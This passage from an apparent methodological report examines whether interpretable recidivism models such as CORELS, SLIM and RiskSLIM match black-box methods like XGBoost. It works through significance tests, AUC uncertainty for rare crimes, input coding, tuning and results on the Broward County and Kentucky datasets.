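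The corrected test may be too strict for ten folds, though. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for repeated random splits, in which the same person can land in several test sets. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't have that source of correlation, because each person is in only one test fold. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026), which studies a different kind of cross-validated test, finds that the ordinary t-test always understates the variance when fold results are positively correlated, and that the corrected version can overstate it. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimate of this variance is right on average for every kind of data. For Broward, the right significance threshold probably lies between those of the two tests, somewhere from 0.011 to 0.015.

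How much repeated splitting helps depends on the method. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give as precise a result as many splits do. With a fifth of the data in each test set, Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies a ceiling of about five. In their simulations, ridge regression reached about five after 200 splits, but a less stable method reached 15, probably because its errors fell on different people each time it was retrained and partly averaged out. (This measure leaves out luck in the training sample.)

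So re-splitting could make the estimate for a random forest more precise, but not the one for COMPAS, because the same formula gets the same number of the 6,907 people right however they are split. The same is true of CORELS when limited to age and priors, since it returned an identical rule list in every fold. Comparing stable models like these more precisely requires more defendants. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) makes the same point about brain scans, noting that the corrected statistic grows with the square root of the number of subjects.

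### "Not significant" and "equivalent"

When a difference isn't significant, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with one that matters. Suppose the random forest and CORELS had the same average accuracy on Broward and gave different predictions for 15% of people. The 95% interval for the true gap would then run from 0.9 points in the forest's favor to 0.9 points in CORELS's favor. Among 100,000 defendants, a gap of 0.9 points is 900 correct predictions.

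To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. If the question is only whether one model is worse, such as a readable model compared with a black box, the test is called a non-inferiority test. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses one on blood panels in Parkinson's disease research. It compares a panel of 50 probes with one of 1,000, using both the corrected t-test and a test of whether the smaller panel's AUC is worse by more than 0.05 or 0.10.

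Margins that wide would be useless for comparing recidivism models, because with a margin of 0.10 the worst and best of the pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe would count as equivalent. One percentage point of accuracy seems a more reasonable margin, though a court with a very large caseload might want a smaller one.

By that standard, the evidence that CORELS matches COMPAS is fairly good. CORELS only has to be no worse, and it scored 0.5 points higher. If the two models disagree on 15% of cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out CORELS being more than about 0.3 points worse. With 30% disagreement and Nadeau and Bengio's stricter variance estimate, the limit is about 1.3 points. So CORELS is at most slightly worse than COMPAS on this dataset, and possibly better.

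It is harder to show that a rule list and a random forest are equivalent, because neither starts out more accurate. If they are equally accurate and make different predictions for 15% of people, a study needs about 13,000 test cases for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and about 51,000 for half a point. The Broward dataset has too few people for either. Of the recidivism datasets in common use, only Kentucky's, with 250,000 records, is large enough for the half-point margin.

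The results of the Broward experiment are consistent with all ten methods being equally accurate, so they are not evidence that the forest is better. They do rule out large advantages, since a flexible model that was three points more accurate would almost certainly have stood out, unless the default settings held it back.

### Rare outcomes

The problem is much worse for rare crimes, because the precision of an AUC then depends mainly on the number of people arrested for the crime. In Zeng and colleagues' test set of about 11,265 prisoners released in 1994, about 80 were arrested for fatal violence. The AUC compares each of them with each of the roughly 11,185 others. That makes nearly 900,000 pairs, but each of the 80 appears in over 11,000 of them, so a few people with unusual records can noticeably change the AUC.

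A standard formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUC from the number of people with and without the outcome. The last column shows how far the best of the main methods was ahead of SLIM, the optimised point score:

| Outcome | Expected cases in the test set | Standard error of one AUC | Best method's lead over SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 6,650 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Drug offence | 2,250 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
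| General violence | 2,150 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Domestic violence | 390 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| Sexual violence | 340 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Fatal violence | 80 | 0.033 | 0.08 |

These are standard errors for one method, and the methods are again tested on the same people. The more similarly two methods rank those people, the more precise the estimated gap between their AUCs. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap equals that of one AUC. If the correlation is higher, as it probably is for two good models with the same 48 predictors, the standard error of the gap is smaller.

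For fatal violence, the 95% interval for boosting's lead over SLIM is about 0.01 to 0.15 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Boosting is probably better, but its advantage could be negligible or large. Its lead of 0.02 over ridge regression could easily be luck. CART and the random forest both scored 0.50, which is 0.20 below boosting. That gap is unlikely to be luck, because it is more than four standard errors even if the models' errors were unrelated.

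Uncertainty is smaller for common outcomes, so SLIM's consistent deficit of about 0.01 looks more likely to be real there. For the outcome "any arrest", a gap of 0.01 is about two standard errors at a correlation of 0.5, and more if the methods rank people more alike. But the published figures have only two decimals, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.73 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02. SLIM trails on outcome after outcome, which suggests a real difference, but the six tests involve the same prisoners and are not independent.

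Some of the imprecision on rare outcomes was avoidable. The full dataset contains about 237 people with a new arrest for fatal violence, but the final comparison uses only the 80 in a single held-out third. Ten-fold cross-validation would have tested every method on all 237 and cut the standard error from 0.033 to about 0.019. It would also have taken considerable computing time, because the solver runs for hours on every problem.

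Even that would not be enough to detect small differences. A study would need about 1,700 people arrested for fatal violence in its test data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC gap of 0.02, again assuming a correlation of 0.5. At an arrest rate of 0.7%, that means about 250,000 released prisoners. Unless the gap is very large, anyone who claims that an interpretable model does or doesn't match a black box at predicting fatal violence is mostly relying on something other than the test results.

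### Falling trees on the Broward and Georgia records

A 2026 experiment shows how much the meaning of "±" matters. *Falling Trees*, by Varun Babbar, Zachery Boner and two colleagues (including Rudin), introduces small decision trees in which a branch that ends early must carry a higher risk than those that end further down the same path. The highest-risk people therefore get their prediction after the fewest questions. The researchers looked for all falling trees that were nearly as good as the best one and averaged their test results. They used the same 6,907 Broward records and 16,264 of the Georgia parole records, with five random splits into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

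| Share of wrong predictions | Broward | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Falling trees | 0.331 ± 0.013 | 0.305 ± 0.003 |
| Falling rule lists | 0.349 ± 0.013 | 0.311 ± 0.007 |
| Sparse trees without the falling rule | 0.330 ± 0.014 | 0.304 ± 0.002 |

The figures after the ± are almost certainly standard deviations over the five splits, although the description of the method calls them standard errors. Another results table has nearly identical figures for the same trees, and its caption labels them standard deviations. The reported spread of 0.013 also matches the standard deviation expected from chance in a Broward test set of about 1,381 people, which is √(0.331 × 0.669 / 1,381) = 0.013. If 0.013 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be more than twice as large as chance in the test set can explain.

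Luck probably explains most of why the Georgia figure looks four times as precise. A test set of 3,253 people should produce a spread of about 0.008, so a spread of 0.003 across the five splits is unusually small. Five numbers are too few to estimate a spread reliably, and treating ±0.003 as the uncertainty of the Georgia result would make small gaps look far more certain than they are.

Babbar and colleagues tested for significance with Welch's t-test, which treats the two methods' results as if they came from unrelated splits. On Broward, falling trees had an error rate 1.8 points lower than falling rule lists, and the reported figures give a p-value of about 0.06, just short of significance. Accounting for the fact that both methods were run on the same splits would probably lower the p-value. But the test also ignores the overlap between the splits. Nadeau and Bengio's correction for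 five 80–20 splits, which replaces the factor of 1/5 in the variance with 1/5 + 1/4, would make the standard error 50% larger. It's therefore unclear whether a better test would find the difference significant.

The gap between falling trees and unrestricted sparse trees is 0.1 points on both datasets, far too small for these data to detect. On the Georgia data, falling trees and falling rule lists made nearly the same number of errors in total. But falling trees missed 12.6% of the people who reoffended and falling rule lists missed 18.3%, a difference several times its standard error, so falling trees must have produced more false positives.

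All of these models are readable, so the results don't show how a black box would have performed on the same people. On Broward, the falling trees' accuracy (66.9%) is so close to that of CORELS (66.5%) that a different split of the records could easily reverse their order.

Babbar and colleagues compared falling trees with boosting on one dataset, where the models had to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Their best falling tree was 71% accurate on a balanced test set of about 1,260 people. Boosting reached 73% with the same yes-or-no inputs as the tree, and 78% with the original continuous measurements. The two-point gap could be due to chance with so few patients. The seven-point gap is about four standard errors, even ignoring that both models were tested on the same patients. Recidivism researchers routinely use test sets large enough to detect a gap of that size almost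 every time.

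## Were the flexible models given a fair test?

In the intensive-care test, boosting gained five points of accuracy when it had the original measurements instead of the yes-or-no inputs that the tree used. The two best-known comparisons in favour of short models, on the Broward and 1994 data, also used yes-or-no inputs, and the Broward one left the flexible methods at their default settings. Either choice could make a flexible model look no more accurate than a short one when it is actually better. A flexible model can also win only because the simple model was badly built.

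### What yes-or-no inputs hide

Zeng and colleagues turned each prisoner's age and record into 48 yes-or-no facts. Age at release became five bands, with everyone 40 or older in the last. The number of prior arrests became four facts: none, at least one, at least two, and at least five. A prisoner with five prior arrests therefore had the same entries on this measure as one with fifty, and about 60% of the prisoners had five or more.

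Suppose 100 prisoners are 40 or older and have at least five prior arrests. Of the 50 who are in their forties, 30 have a new arrest, and of the 50 who are older, 15 do. If the data record their ages only as "40 or older", a model can't distinguish these 100 people, and the best prediction is no new arrest for all of them, which is right 55 times. With exact ages, a decision tree can split the group at 50, predict a new arrest only for the younger half, and be right 65 times.

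The same yes-or-no coding helps a regression. Given exact ages, a plain logistic regression applies the same weight to every year of life. Given five age bands, it can weight each band separately and so approximate a curve. Forests and boosting don't need the bands, because they find their own cut-offs, and they lose the detail within each band. Their only remaining advantage is that they can combine facts. The coding therefore narrows the gap both by helping the regression and by taking information from the flexible models.

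### The 1994 prisoners with exact ages and counts

To check how much this mattered, Zeng and colleagues reran every method except SLIM, their optimised point score, on 25 continuous variables instead of the 48 yes-or-no facts. They called the differences minor. Across eight methods and six outcomes, 38 of the 48 AUCs changed by 3% or less.

The methods that gained most had either done badly on the same outcome or had few cases to learn from. On drug arrests, CART rose from 0.59 to 0.62 (4.6%) and C5.0 trees rose from 0.63 to 0.66 (4.2%, though the main text gives 4.6% for both). Both were still at least 0.08 behind SLIM. A support vector machine rose from 0.69 to 0.74 (7.7%) on fatal violence, but the test set had only about 80 such arrests, so the gain could easily be luck.

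Some of the losses were larger. On domestic violence, the random forest fell from 0.64 to 0.51, probably because exact values gave it more noise to fit. Ridge regression fell from 0.77 to 0.70, as one would expect if the bands had let it fit curved relationships that it can't fit with exact values alone.

In the more informative rerun, the methods had both kinds of input, 66 variables in all. The table shows the test AUCs for boosting and for the penalised regression that sets many weights to zero. SLIM was given only the yes-or-no inputs, so its scores come from those.

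| Outcome | SLIM | Regression, yes-or-no | Regression, both | Boosting, yes-or-no | Boosting, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Drug offence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| General violence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Fatal violence | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

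Across the outcomes other than fatal violence, boosting's average AUC lead over SLIM doubles, from about 0.01 to about 0.02. The change is clearest for any arrest, where the lead grows from 0.01 to 0.03, several times what chance would produce with 11,000 test cases. "Minor" fairly describes the change in each method's own results, but the differences between methods were also minor, and boosting's lead over SLIM is no longer negligible. In the earlier calculation for a city with 100,000 defendants, a 0.01 difference in AUC corresponded to about 200 prevented rearrests.

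Boosting's lead over the regression grew less, from almost nothing to about 0.01, and much of that increase came from the regression doing slightly worse on domestic and sexual violence. So the richer inputs mainly widened the gap between the eight-term score and the other models, with much less effect on the gap between the black-box models and the regression.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SLIM, though, because SLIM could have used finer categories, such as ten or more prior arrests, and still produced a score with eight lines. Zeng and colleagues preferred yes-or-no inputs because they are easier to read and make SLIM's search easier to solve, and they did not test how much of the loss finer categories would have recovered. The extra 0.01 is therefore the loss from a short score built from those particular categories, and short scores in general may lose less.

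### Default settings

Flexible methods have settings that an analyst must choose. In boosting, these include the number of trees, their depth and how much each new tree may correct the earlier ones. Too many deep trees will fit noise, and too few will miss real patterns.

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with standard methods run at default settings on 13 yes-or-no features of the Broward defendants. Both the settings and the coding put the flexible methods at a disadvantage, and the coding was probably worse. Thirteen yes-or-no features can describe at most 8,192 kinds of person, and far fewer in practice because the age bands are mutually exclusive. No setting can make a forest distinguish two people with identical entries. Bansak's boosted trees used seven predictors, including age and the number of prior charges, and were only about 0.7 points more accurate than regression, so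 the Broward design probably didn't obscure a large advantage for flexible models.

How much accuracy a model loses at default settings depends on the method. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for data in tables, rates methods with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. CatBoost, a popular boosting program, scored 1432 at its defaults and 1475 after tuning. By the usual Elo formula, the tuned version would beat the default one on about 56% of datasets. RealMLP, a neural network, went from 1246 to 1349 with tuning, and to 1569 when the benchmark also averaged several tuned versions, which would beat the default on about 87% of datasets. A tie between a rule list and an untuned neural network is therefore only weak evidence that the rule list is as accurate as flexible models can be, and a tie with untuned boosting is stronger evidence.

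The 1994 study tuned its black-box models. Zeng and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for boosting, with up to 3,000 trees, at each of 19 pairs of error costs. They tried 28 combinations for the support vector machine and 12 for the random forest. They ran C5.0, one of the readable methods, at its default settings, so its poor results on rare crimes may partly reflect a lack of tuning.

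The forest's grid also left out the mix of cases, which Berk's group had varied. It covered only how many cases each tree saw and how small the final groups could be, so the forest's failure on fatal violence applies only to forests trained this way. This doesn't improve SLIM's standing against black boxes, because boosting did well on the same outcome.

### Nested cross-validation

Tuning can also favour the flexible model unfairly. Suppose an analyst tries 48 equally good settings, and chance moves each one's test AUC by about 0.01. If those errors were independent, the best of the 48 would look about 0.02 better than it is. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all 48 versions are tested on the same people, but 0.02 is as large as most of the disputed gaps between models. A plain logistic regression has nothing to tune, so its AUC is not inflated in this way.

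Nested cross-validation removes the bonus by keeping the people who choose the settings apart from the people who test the model:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Split the other four parts again, and use these inner splits to try every combination of settings.
3. Train a model on all four parts with the settings that did best.
4. Test that model once on the part set aside, then repeat the whole procedure with each of the other parts.

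Nested cross-validation measures the performance of a method together with its tuning, which is what an agency would get if it followed the same steps. Zeng and colleagues used cross-validation for tuning but tested only once, on a held-out third of the data, which is just as fair but less precise. In the two-state study, Wang and colleagues also tuned their models by nested cross-validation, and their best interpretable and best black-box models still performed similarly.

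The Dutch study was probably the fairest test of flexible models on criminal records, since it combined full conviction counts with tuning and a long automated search. Regression still matched them, so crude inputs and default settings can't fully explain the ties.

Several of the studies that reported better results from machine learning, including those in Philadelphia and Ontario, compared it with a simple model that was at a disadvantage. A fair test requires as much care with the regression as with the random forest, and few studies other than the Dutch ones describe taking that care.

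### What the systematic reviews found

In one of two reviews of this literature as a whole, Kozhevnikova and colleagues searched for black-box models of violence up to September 2025. The version published in July 2026 covers 40 models from 38 studies and gives an AUC range of 0.50 to 0.98, where the earlier preprint gave 0.68 to 0.99. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. Only 29 of the studies reported an AUC, and only eight reported calibration.

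The missing calibration figures matter for a comparison with regression. Kozhevnikova and colleagues note that logistic regression usually calibrates better than complex models on routine data. Studies that report only AUC therefore omit the measure on which regression is most likely to outperform complex models.

Most of the problems found with PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models that covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, were in the studies' analysis. In six studies, the predictors may have formed part of the definition of the outcome, which would make prediction look far easier than it is. Eight models started from predictors that the researchers had picked by testing each one against the outcome, which the checklist advises against. One forest model for violence on hospital wards had 67 predictors and 26 violent cases, and its reported AUC was 0.91.

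Faults like these mostly make the flexible model look more accurate than it is. When researchers tested a model on people from another place or period, the AUC fell every time, by between 0.04 and 0.16. The review left out regressions, so it doesn't show whether their AUC would have fallen as far. Its recommendation to keep simpler methods for routine records rests partly on an earlier review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction. Of the studies in the review, only the two-state study by Wang and colleagues, who were arguing for readable models, carried out every procedure the checklist requires.

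Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, reviewed 12 recidivism studies found in a search up to January 2022. They kept the best model from each study and reported an average accuracy of 0.81 and an average AUC of 0.74. They concluded that simple models such as logistic regression predict about as well as complex ones such as random forests, and that more complexity doesn't seem essential.

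This conclusion rests on a tally in which logistic regression, including penalised versions, came out best in five studies and random forests in four. (Travaini and colleagues also count LogitBoost as a variant of logistic regression, but it is a form of boosting.) One of the four random-forest wins was in the Ontario study, which did not include a regression model.

The average accuracy means very little, because it mixes outcomes with different base rates. The highest figure, 0.96, is for sexual reconviction in the Dutch data, where predicting that nobody would be reconvicted would also have been right about 96% of the time. Another high figure, 0.87, comes from only 204 men in Indian prisons. The AUCs are easier to compare, and they range only from 0.69 to 0.78, which is similar to or slightly above the range for the older pretrial tools.

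The reviews disagree about the quality of the studies. Travaini and colleagues rated nine of their 12 studies at low risk of bias, while Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of 38 at high risk. This is partly because Travaini and colleagues used ROBIS, a tool for judging systematic reviews, on studies that were not reviews. Both reviews include a Finnish study by Salo and colleagues, whose random forest for violent reoffending had about five cases per predictor. Travaini and colleagues rated the study at low risk, but under the guideline in the other review, a study needs more than 20 cases per predictor. Kozhevnikova and colleagues used the more suitable tool, so their review deserves more weight.

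Both reviews agree that researchers say too little about how they prepared the data. Only four of the 12 studies that Travaini and colleagues reviewed described any preparation, such as selecting or standardising the inputs. For the other eight, a reader can't tell whether the regression used a log-transformed input or the random forest used exact ages.

### Benchmarks of readable models outside criminal justice

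Broader benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they give every method the same inputs and the same time for tuning. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared seven readable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, with up to 50 attempts, and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

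The explainable boosting machine, which fits a separate curve for each input, did slightly better than the rest. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated, did worst. Billa and colleagues couldn't reliably separate the performance of the other five, which included logistic regression and decision trees. They also couldn't predict which method would do best from features of the data such as size, class balance and the overlap between the two groups. A county therefore can't infer from a general benchmark which readable method will suit its own records, and has to test several.

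One of their comparisons bears on Rudin's argument against trees grown one split at a time. GOSDT, a program that searches for a provably optimal small tree, was nearly as accurate as ordinary trees. Its trees were much smaller but took about a hundred times longer to train. Optimisation therefore made the trees easier to read but no more accurate, which matches the SLIM result for any arrest at a single cut-off. GOSDT's performance also depended on how balanced the two outcomes were, which is a concern for using it on rare crimes.

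Billa and colleagues included no black-box models, so their study can't show how readability affects accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared black-box models with additive models, the family that includes the explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though from a narrower set of datasets. Additive models can use exact ages and arrest counts, so they avoid the disadvantage that short scores have from coding inputs as yes or no. But a defendant would have to read a chart for each input instead of adding up five numbers.

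### Newer flexible methods

The recidivism studies tested random forests, boosting and small neural networks, which are no longer the strongest methods for tables of data. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets. It makes predictions for a new table without further training, so it hardly matters whether it is run with default settings.

TabPFN does well on general benchmarks. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that the model, before the paper's own improvements, averaged an AUC of 0.929 on 29 datasets and took about three seconds. Two boosting programs averaged 0.920 and took about four hours each. In *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025), TabPFN was the best method on 25% of 261 small and medium-sized datasets, compared with 9% for CatBoost. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average lead over boosting of 0.026 on 49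 datasets, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.047.

Credit scoring is the task in this work most similar to recidivism prediction, since it also uses a person's record to predict whether something will go wrong. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the study included regression as the industry's reference model, not as a serious competitor, so some of the lead may come from nonlinear relationships that a careful analyst would have built into the regression. None of the recidivism comparisons described so far included a tabular foundation model, so the ties they report apply to an older generation of black boxes.

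Public benchmarks can also overstate the accuracy of flexible models. If the same record appears in both the training and test data, a model with enough capacity can memorize the answer, but a three-line rule list can't. *TabReD* (2024) found some form of leakage, including near-duplicate records, in 11 of 100 benchmark datasets. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) lists a dataset called "compass" among those with duplicates. This is very probably a version of the Broward COMPAS records, so a flexible model's large lead on it may come from the duplicates.

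## Do larger samples and more predictors open a gap?

A flexible model has to learn patterns that an analyst builds into a regression, so it should gain more from extra data. Suppose men under 25 with several recent drug charges make up 3% of defendants, and their true risk is five percentage points higher than a regression predicts by adding up the separate effects of age, sex and charges. A file of 2,000 people contains about 60 such men, and the share of them who reoffend will typically differ from their true risk by about six points by chance. A random forest that singles them out may therefore learn noise instead of the five-point difference. A file of 250,000 people contains 7,500 such men, so the chance error falls to about half a point and the forest will almost certainly learn the pattern.

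A regression needs far fewer cases than a flexible model because it estimates each weight from everyone in the file. It also stops improving sooner, because it can't capture a pattern that depends on a combination of predictors unless an analyst adds a term for it. If criminal records contain many such patterns, regression should be at least as accurate as a flexible model in small files and less accurate in large ones. Extra predictors should also favor the flexible model. Seven predictors form 21 pairs and 40 form 780, far too many for an analyst to test by hand. But most of the 780 will be noise, so a flexible model also needs more cases to sort through them.

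Most of the results in which regression was about as accurate as flexible models come from training sets of between a few thousand and about 20,000 people, which may be too few to show a gap. The New York bail study doesn't resolve the question, because it compared boosted trees with judges.

### Twelve predictions in Broward County and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues ran the same methods on a small dataset and a large one. The small one covers 1,954 people in Broward County. The researchers started with 11,757 people and kept those whose Public Safety Assessment (PSA) they could also compute. The PSA is a published point score that many US courts use in bail decisions. The large dataset covers 250,778 people in Kentucky and has 40 columns, mostly counts of prior charges by type. The researchers predicted six kinds of new charge (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) within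 six months and within two years, which makes twelve tasks per place. The rarest outcome was a violent charge within six months in Kentucky (0.7% of people), and the most common was any charge within two years in Broward (45.5%).

They classed five methods as non-interpretable: ridge regression, the LASSO (a penalised regression that sets many weights to zero), a linear support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost, a boosting program. They classed four as interpretable: CART, RiskSLIM, the explainable boosting machine and "additive stumps", which applies the LASSO to yes-or-no facts such as "two or more prior arrests".

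Besides a curve for each input, an explainable boosting machine has a few terms for pairs of inputs:

s = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + … + f₁₂(age, prior arrests) + …

The logistic formula then converts s into a probability. To fit the curves, the program goes through the inputs in turn, adding a very small tree that splits on that input alone and corrects a little of the remaining error. After many rounds, the trees for each input add up to a curve of almost any shape. The program also looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the error left over. Suppose the constant is −1.3, and the machine adds 0.3 for being 22, 0.5 for three prior arrests and 0.1 for the combination. Then s is −0.4, which gives a risk of 40%.

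A defendant could check this from three charts, though a real model may have one for every input. The model's curves can automatically capture the bends that the Dutch researchers added to their regression by hand. Unlike a deep tree, the model cannot combine three or more inputs at once.

RiskSLIM's Kentucky score for any new conviction within two years is far simpler. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for three or more and another for five or more. The totals convert to the same risks as in the group's Broward score, from 12% for no points to 73% for three. The score doesn't use age, so a 19-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same number of prior arrests get the same risk.

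### No leader in Broward County

These are the AUCs for the two-year outcomes in Broward, averaged over five folds, with the standard deviation across folds in brackets.

| Outcome | Ridge regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable boosting | RiskSLIM | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any charge | 0.670 (0.021) | 0.658 (0.027) | 0.655 (0.022) | 0.664 (0.027) | 0.624 (0.022) | 0.613 (0.025) |
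| Violent | 0.675 (0.037) | 0.671 (0.036) | 0.676 (0.048) | 0.673 (0.045) | 0.655 (0.055) | 0.613 (0.045) |
| Drug | 0.711 (0.048) | 0.703 (0.040) | 0.722 (0.039) | 0.685 (0.043) | 0.697 (0.027) | 0.666 (0.026) |
| Property | 0.717 (0.052) | 0.712 (0.027) | 0.733 (0.034) | 0.736 (0.034) | 0.717 (0.020) | 0.686 (0.059) |
| Felony | 0.646 (0.041) | 0.647 (0.046) | 0.644 (0.037) | 0.655 (0.050) | 0.590 (0.036) | 0.596 (0.033) |
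| Misdemeanour | 0.630 (0.019) | 0.629 (0.027) | 0.627 (0.024) | 0.636 (0.029) | 0.579 (0.015) | 0.577 (0.036) |

No method was best on every outcome. Ridge regression tied for first on the any-charge outcome, XGBoost was narrowly ahead on violent charges, the LASSO led on drug charges with an AUC of 0.733, and the explainable boosting machine led or tied for first on the other three outcomes. CART came last or second to last on every outcome. RiskSLIM was close to the best models on property charges but was 0.046 behind ridge on the any-charge outcome. Both existing tools did worse on that outcome than the best new models, with an AUC of 0.631 for COMPAS and 0.605 for the PSA.

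Each test fold contained only about 390 people, which is why most of the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.05. Even with all 1,954 people in the test, the standard error of one AUC for any charge is about 0.012. So the Broward file is too small to show a gap of 0.01 if one exists, and its size puts flexible models at a disadvantage in training.

### A small, steady lead for boosting in Kentucky

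| Outcome | Ridge regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable boosting | RiskSLIM | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any conviction | 0.745 (0.004) | 0.753 (0.003) | 0.759 (0.003) | 0.751 (0.004) | 0.708 (0.003) | 0.746 (0.003) |
| Violent | 0.768 (0.002) | 0.777 (0.005) | 0.784 (0.004) | 0.777 (0.004) | 0.744 (0.008) | 0.763 (0.007) |
| Drug | 0.730 (0.003) | 0.743 (0.002) | 0.749 (0.002) | 0.740 (0.001) | 0.708 (0.005) | 0.736 (0.002) |
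| Property | 0.785 (0.005) | 0.801 (0.004) | 0.806 (0.004) | 0.798 (0.006) | 0.761 (0.003) | 0.790 (0.003) |
| Felony | 0.765 (0.001) | 0.779 (0.002) | 0.784 (0.001) | 0.776 (0.001) | 0.757 (0.007) | 0.771 (0.002) |
| Misdemeanour | 0.729 (0.005) | 0.738 (0.005) | 0.744 (0.005) | 0.735 (0.005) | 0.701 (0.002) | 0.730 (0.005) |

XGBoost had the highest AUC on all twelve Kentucky tasks. Its average lead over ridge regression was about 0.021, compared with almost zero in Broward, as one would expect if flexible models need large samples. The best readable model trailed XGBoost by 0.007 to 0.009 on the two-year outcomes and by 0.004 to 0.015 on the six-month ones.

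Ridge regression used the raw counts of charges, so some of XGBoost's lead may come from fitting curved relationships that an analyst could have added to the regression. The explainable boosting machine allows a rough check because it fits curves but few combinations of inputs. On the two-year outcomes, it beat ridge by 0.009 on average, and XGBoost beat it by another 0.008. So an interpretable model that fits curves closes about half of XGBoost's lead over ridge, and the other half probably comes from combinations of inputs.

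The split is only approximate because the researchers did little tuning of either program on the Kentucky data. They tried one group of settings for the explainable boosting machine, because it was slow to train, and six combinations for XGBoost.

CART did much better in Kentucky than in Broward and matched ridge regression. But the researchers let its Kentucky trees grow to as many as ten levels, and a tree that deep can have over 1,000 final groups. That is too many for anyone to check in full, though a judge can still trace one defendant's path through the tree.

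RiskSLIM trailed XGBoost by 0.027 to 0.051 on the two-year outcomes and by up to 0.069 at six months. More data made it more stable but not more accurate. On every two-year outcome, at least four of the five folds produced the same score, but a score with three thresholds on one variable stops improving long before it has data on 250,000 people. RiskSLIM did no better than the PSA at predicting any conviction within two years (0.708 against 0.711), even though it was trained on local records and the PSA's points come from about 1.5 million cases in some 300 jurisdictions.

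Some of this loss may come from how the researchers trained RiskSLIM. They used a LASSO to pick a few yes-or-no predictors, gave the solver 1,000 seconds, and added more predictors only while the solver kept finishing in time and the validation results kept improving. A longer search over more predictors might find a better score.

Wang and colleagues base their conclusion that interpretable models do as well as black boxes mainly on the explainable boosting machine and the 28-term additive model. The Kentucky results don't support that conclusion for a score that fits on a card. In the 1994 prisoner data, SLIM came within 0.02 of the best method on five of six outcomes. The difference from Kentucky may come from SLIM's eight terms and wider choice of facts.

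### Whether the Kentucky gaps are real, and who they affect

The 0.008 AUC gap between XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine in predicting any conviction is almost certainly real. With 250,778 people, about 51,000 of whom had a new conviction, the standard error of one AUC is about 0.0013. Both models ranked the same people, so the standard error of the gap should be no larger, making the gap at least six standard errors. XGBoost also led on the other eleven tasks, though these overlap.

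Violent convictions within six months are the exception. Only about 1,750 people had one, so the standard error of one AUC is about 0.006, which is larger than the gap of 0.004.

To see what the gaps would mean in practice, suppose a court system has 100,000 defendants, 20,400 of whom would be convicted of a new charge within two years if released, and it detains the 25,000 with the highest predicted risk. On the same bell-curve assumption as in the earlier calculation for 100,000 defendants, the four Kentucky models would give these results:

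| Model | AUC | Future offenders detained | Others detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 10,790 | 14,210 |
| Explainable boosting | 0.751 | 10,580 | 14,420 |
| Ridge regression | 0.745 | 10,430 | 14,570 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.708 | 9,500 | 15,500 |

Choosing the explainable boosting machine over XGBoost would mean detaining about 210 more people who would not have been convicted again, and releasing about 210 more who would. Choosing RiskSLIM would raise both figures to about 1,300. (The last row is the roughest, because a score with only four possible totals doesn't produce a bell curve, and a court would have to break many ties to detain exactly 25,000.)

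The net figures understate how many people the choice of model affects. If XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine agreed on 23,000 of the 25,000 detainees, each would select 2,000 people whom the other would release, and XGBoost's 2,000 would include about 210 more future offenders. The choice of model would decide whether these 4,000 people, mainly defendants close to the cut-off, were jailed, but most of the differences would not make the system more accurate overall.

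### A large sample from somewhere else

Besides being larger, the Kentucky file covers a whole state, while the Broward file covers one county, and only the Kentucky file restricts the outcome to charges that ended in a conviction. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing a method's AUC between the two places, and they call sample size only a potential explanation for boosting's lead. A cleaner test would train every method on random subsets of the Kentucky file, from 2,000 people up to 200,000, to find the size at which boosting pulls ahead.

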